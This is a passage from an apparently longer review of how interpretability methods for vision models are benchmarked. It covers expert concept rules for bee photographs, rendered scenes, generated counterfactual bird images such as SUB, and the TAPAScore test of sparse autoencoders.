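OpenAI's o3 drafted each list of criteria from published research, and experts, ten in total across all the tasks, then corrected it. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. This may be because the drafts were good, or because people tend to accept suggestions they are asked to review, as ImageNet's annotators did with proposed class names. A list drafted by one language model may also favour the points that other language models are likely to mention.

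Experts reviewed 10 to 20 scored examples per dataset and largely agreed with the ratings, although the instructions for the medical tasks needed more work first. Doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the experts, carried out the more detailed check, which covered 35 examples. Havaldar and colleagues say a larger study with more experts would have been better.

### What a rule saves and what it can spoil

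The three bee rules contain eight conditions in total, while labelling four concepts in 600 photographs would take 2,400 judgements. The rules reduce the labelling work only for the answer key, since the concept predictors still needed 4,119 labelled training examples and 577 test examples.

A rule is also perfectly consistent, which is an advantage when it is right. When it is wrong, consistency can make a poor explanation look perfect. In the bee templates, only sweat bees have pollen and only sweat bees have green heads, so the two concepts have identical labels throughout the benchmark. Suppose pollen is visible on 120 of the 200 sweat bees and on no other bee. One unit detects pollen perfectly, and another detects green heads perfectly. Their correlations with the labels for "pollen" would be as follows:

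| Labels for "pollen" | Pollen detector | Green-head detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for each photograph | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Copied from the expert's template | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| One crowd worker with a 13% error rate | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The template and the crowd worker both mislabel about 13% of the photographs. The worker's errors are scattered, so the pollen detector still ranks higher. But the template's errors all fall on green-headed bees, which reverses the ranking. The real templates are probably less accurate than the one in this example, because bumble bees and hairy leg bees also carry pollen on their hind legs.

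Errors in a rule are harder to notice than a crowd's errors because there are no conflicting votes. A second expert who wrote the rules independently could expose some of these errors, as could a small sample of image-level labels. If pollen is visible on 60% of sweat bees, labelling 50 photographs would estimate that share to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to show clearly that the template is unreliable. Once found, a wrong condition can be corrected with one edit, whereas scattered labelling errors have to be found image by image. An edit cannot fix the pollen template, though, because neither "present" nor "absent" is right for every sweat bee.

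The criterion for mass maps avoids this problem because a program checks the density of the pixels in each map, so a void counts only if the map contains one. The experts could still have misjudged what counts as a cluster, and that mistake would affect all 110,000 maps. A comparable check for the bees would need a program that can tell whether a leg is visible and carries pollen, and training it would again require image-level labels.

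## Edited and synthetic images as a check on human labels

When a program draws a bee with pollen on its legs, nobody has to check the image for pollen afterwards. The program can also draw the same bee without pollen. Removing the pollen from a picture of a green-headed bee would show whether a unit detects pollen or green heads, which the expert's template cannot show. Pairs of images that differ in only one feature rarely occur naturally. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that even a handwritten "2" and a handwritten "3" differ in style and stroke width as well.

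### Rendered scenes and removable beaks

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) needed no human labellers for *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Their software rendered 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple shapes on a plain grey surface. It then rendered each scene again with the lights off and a different colour for every object, which produced an exact mask of each one. A network answers questions about the scenes, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere has, and a heatmap scores well if most of its heat falls on that sphere. The background is the same in every scene, so it gives the network no clues, unlike rails in a photo, which can help a network recognise a train.

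Even with exact masks, benchmark designers must decide which objects a heatmap should highlight. If the question is how many objects are to the left of the grey cube, both the cube and the objects to be counted are relevant. Arras and colleagues therefore made four masks for each complex question, ranging from one covering the objects singled out in the question to one covering every object in the scene.

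Rankings may also not hold for other images. Grad-CAM was generally the best method on CheXlocalize's X-rays but one of the two worst on these scenes, although the two benchmarks used different networks and scoring rules.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Their software can draw the same bird without its beak, and the resulting drop in the network's score for the species shows how much the network relied on the beak. The training images included birds with missing parts, so a missing beak would not lower the score just by being unusual. A good explanation should rank the five parts in the same order as these drops, which tests faithfulness more directly than comparing the explanation with a human-drawn outline.

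Only one person, an expert, checked the images, and identified 97.4% of the test birds, which confirmed that the task was solvable. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their images do not represent natural ones, and that removing one part at a time assumes the network processes each part separately, which may not be true.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Models trained on photographs of real birds need more realistic test images than rendered ones. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to produce pictures of CUB species with one attribute replaced. Unlike a renderer, which draws exactly what its program specifies, a generator may not produce what the researcher asked for. For example, a prompt for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay.

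To prevent this, Bader and colleagues generated two images together from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the generator's predictions for the two images wherever they were similar. They then gradually let the images diverge and kept only the jay.

They also filtered heavily:

| Step | What remained |
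|---|---|
| Draw 20 ordinary images of each species and keep the species that a bird classifier always recognised | 33 of 200 species |
| Ask a question-answering model about CUB's photographs and keep the attributes it identified with at least 90% accuracy | 45 of 312 attributes |
| Combine every species with every attribute | 1,485 pairings |
| Draw 500 images per pairing, keep the 50 on which the model was most confident of the new attribute, and drop pairings with too few correct images | 831 pairings |
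| Have people judge 40 images per attribute, then drop unreliable attributes and faulty pairings | 768 pairings with 32 attributes |

SUB contains 38,400 images. Four volunteers did the human checks. Bader and colleagues report that 98.9% of SUB's labels are correct for the 17 attributes it shares with the usual CUB set, compared with 57.5% of CUB's.

The comparison is biased in SUB's favor. CUB's figure is the share of photographs in which the worker marked an attribute that the species is supposed to have, so it falls when the relevant body part, such as a wing, is hidden. SUB's figure comes from the same check that was used to decide which attributes to keep. The volunteers also saw the attribute's name and answered whether it was present, the kind of question that led ImageNet's annotators to say yes too often. In a second study, they chose among all the options for the body part and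 picked the intended one 94.0% of the time.

That is still accurate enough to expose large failures in concept bottleneck models:

| | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the replaced one |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Bottleneck model trained on class-level labels | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Bottleneck model trained on image-level labels | 32.8% | 26.4% |

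The model trained on class-level labels predicted the attribute that had been replaced more often than the one shown in the picture, such as a jay's original blue crown instead of its new yellow one, though its concept accuracy on CUB's own test photographs was 96.7%. This supports the suspicion from the CUB audit that such models recognise the species and list its usual attributes.

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. However, the concept embedding model must have responded to the change in many images, because it predicted the new attribute more than three times as often as the replaced one, while random guessing would predict each half the time. Some of the remaining failures may come from the generator's style. Testing the models' concept predictions on ordinary generated blue jays would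 show how many.

### Matching features to human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders by making pairs of images that show the same subject before and after a change, which SUB does not contain. They trained the autoencoders on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, for the photographs in CUB and in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with object labels.

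The researchers first matched each autoencoder's features to the human labels, counting a feature as active on a photograph if its value was above zero. The simplest match for an attribute is the single feature with the highest F1 against the labels. But an autoencoder often splits a concept among several features, so their preferred method, fully binary matching pursuit, matches each attribute to a small group of features.

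Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs are labelled "striped breast". Feature A is active on 50 photographs, of which 45 have the label. Feature B is active on 45 other photographs, of which 40 have it. The method works as follows:

1. It picks the feature that fits the labels best on a version of F1 that favours precision. This is feature A, whose ordinary F1 is 0.60.
2. It sets aside the 45 striped breasts that A has found and looks for the feature that best fits the remaining 55. This is feature B.
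3. It now counts a photograph as striped if either feature is active, which raises F1 to 2 × 85 / (95 + 100), or 0.87.
4. It stops when another feature would not raise F1, or when the group has three features.

The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. A larger autoencoder has more features that might match an attribute by chance, so when comparing sizes the researchers subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

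### One edited pair

A feature that matches "striped breast" might actually respond to sparrows, many of which have striped breasts. The edited images test for this. In synCUB, an image generator receives a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, with instructions to change only that attribute. In synCOCO, the generator removes every instance of one kind of object, such as an umbrella, and leaves the rest of the scene alone.

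Klotz and colleagues then calculate the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore:

TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

The change is 1 if none of the attribute's matched features was active before the edit and at least one is active afterwards. It is −1 in the opposite case and 0 if nothing switches. Suppose an edit gives a plain-breasted goldfinch a striped breast, and the matching has assigned A and B to "striped" and C to "solid":

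| | Original | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Striped": A or B is active | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Solid": C is active | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The pair scores 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. If C stayed active, the pair would score 1. If A and B were really sparrow features, they would stay inactive on the goldfinch, and the pair would lose another point. On synCOCO the maximum is 1, because nothing is added.

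As a basic check, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The matching score and TAPAScore were both clearly higher for the trained autoencoders, and TAPAScore was close to zero for the untrained one and the random activations. Three existing measures did worse. One barely changed, another failed on the birds but not on the everyday scenes, and the third gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones. But a measure that passes this check could still rank two trained autoencoders in the wrong order.

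### Better matches, weaker responses

Klotz and colleagues compared four autoencoder designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive, with between 128 and 4,096 features. These are the results for autoencoders trained on CLIP:

| Design | Birds: match with labels | Birds: response to edits | Everyday scenes: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Best at 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls at larger sizes |
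| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Closely follows the match | Falls at larger sizes |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Closely follows the match | Best at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

On the everyday scenes, all four autoencoder designs matched the labels better as they grew, until the match levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that size, three of the four eventually responded less well to edits. A researcher who checked only the labels would have had no reason to avoid the largest autoencoders.

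One of the paper's examples suggests a cause. In a TopK autoencoder with 2,048 features, the four top images for the feature matched to "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one had no visible ball. If an edit removed the ball from a tennis court, this feature would probably stay active. A larger autoencoder can have more features that each respond to a narrow setting, and a few of them together can fit the labels well.

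The decline was milder with DINOv2, and the Matryoshka design's response to edited birds improved up to the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues' advice to use a moderate number of features is therefore sensible for CLIP but less certain for other models.

Across all the autoencoder designs and sizes tested with CLIP, those that matched the bird labels better also tended to respond better to image edits. For the everyday scenes, there was almost no relationship when matching used groups of features, and a negative one when it used single features.

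### Where the human labels return

TAPAScore still depends on the crowd despite the edits, because CUB's labels, each from a single worker, determine which features the score is used to test. Klotz and colleagues name this as their main limitation and say that poor annotations make TAPAScore unreliable too.

Suppose the workers usually overlooked stripes on birds other than sparrows. A sparrow feature would then fit the label "striped breast" better than a stripe feature would. If an edit added stripes to a goldfinch, the sparrow feature would not respond, and the autoencoder would get a low score even though it has a feature for stripes. A low TAPAScore can therefore result from a poor autoencoder or from poor labels. Researchers could avoid the problem with labels by choosing the features that respond to half of the edited pairs and testing them on the other half.

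The paper's examples include doubtful labels. For the features matched to "striped breast", all four top images fitted the description, although one showed the stripes only partly and another was clearly mislabelled. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top images lacked the label because the orange was on the underside. The workers were right in that case, and the features had captured the colour but not its position.

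People also had to check the edits. For synCUB, a classifier trained on CUB's crowd labels flagged 54% of the 3,063 generated pairs as possibly wrong. Four authors reviewed the flagged pairs and removed 130, or about 8%. The other 46% went into the dataset without review.

The researchers later rechecked 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs without knowing which were which. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones, and estimated the remaining error rate among unflagged pairs at roughly 10%. The flagged pairs may be no cleaner, because a much larger share of them failed the recheck than failed the original review. The original review averaged several people's scores, which may have made it more lenient.

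Removing everyday objects was harder. The authors reviewed all 2,504 synCOCO pairs that had passed the classifier and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. They also reviewed 1,488 of the pairs that the classifier had flagged and accepted 63%. The classifier was a poor substitute for human review. All 2,534 pairs in the final dataset passed human review, but only one person judged each pair.

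An edit can also change more than it should. Klotz and colleagues measured how often the features for an untouched attribute switched on or off, and found an average of 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider this low, but in synCUB's bird images about one untouched attribute in five appeared to change. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because CUB's attributes overlap. For example, turning a bird's breast red also changes the colour of its underparts.

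### What the generator cannot draw

Filtering makes the remaining images more reliable, but it removes the concepts hardest to draw or recognise. Of SUB's 32 attributes, 27 are colours, four are patterns and one is a beak shape. SUB included an attribute only if a question-answering model recognised it in CUB's photographs. Such a benchmark provides little evidence about the concepts for which researchers most need an expert.

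Some concepts are also hard to remove from an image because they are not separate things in it. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, asked a generator to remove concepts from photographs while changing as little else as possible. The grass behind a golf ball can be removed, but they also asked for a version without "sphericity", and it is hard to see how a golf ball could lose that and still be one. The study also tests whether generated pictures of a concept can replace collected ones. This test needs real pictures as the standard, and for textures these come from the crowd-labelled Describable Textures Dataset.

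Image generators have made gross errors with specialist subjects. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) prompted six of them for a plant cell, and FLUX.1 drew leaves inside it while DALL-E 3 added a slice of orange. Human raters still gave FLUX.1 the highest biology score of the six. Newer generators may well avoid such obvious mistakes, but subtler ones are harder for a non-expert to notice. *TaxaDiffusion* (2025) introduces a generator trained specifically on species and reports that, in its examples, the general methods used for comparison failed to produce the correct species.

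According to *TaxaAdapter* (2026), the usual automatic measures of image quality respond mainly to colour and texture and correlate only weakly with the traits that define a species. The paper's alternative is to have a language model describe real and generated images of each species and then compare the descriptions. This can reveal a missing trait, but only if the language model can recognise it.

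Edited skin images raise the same difficulty. If an edit is meant to turn a typical pigment network into an atypical one, a dermatologist has to confirm that it did. One opinion may not be enough, because the EASY experts often disagreed about this distinction.
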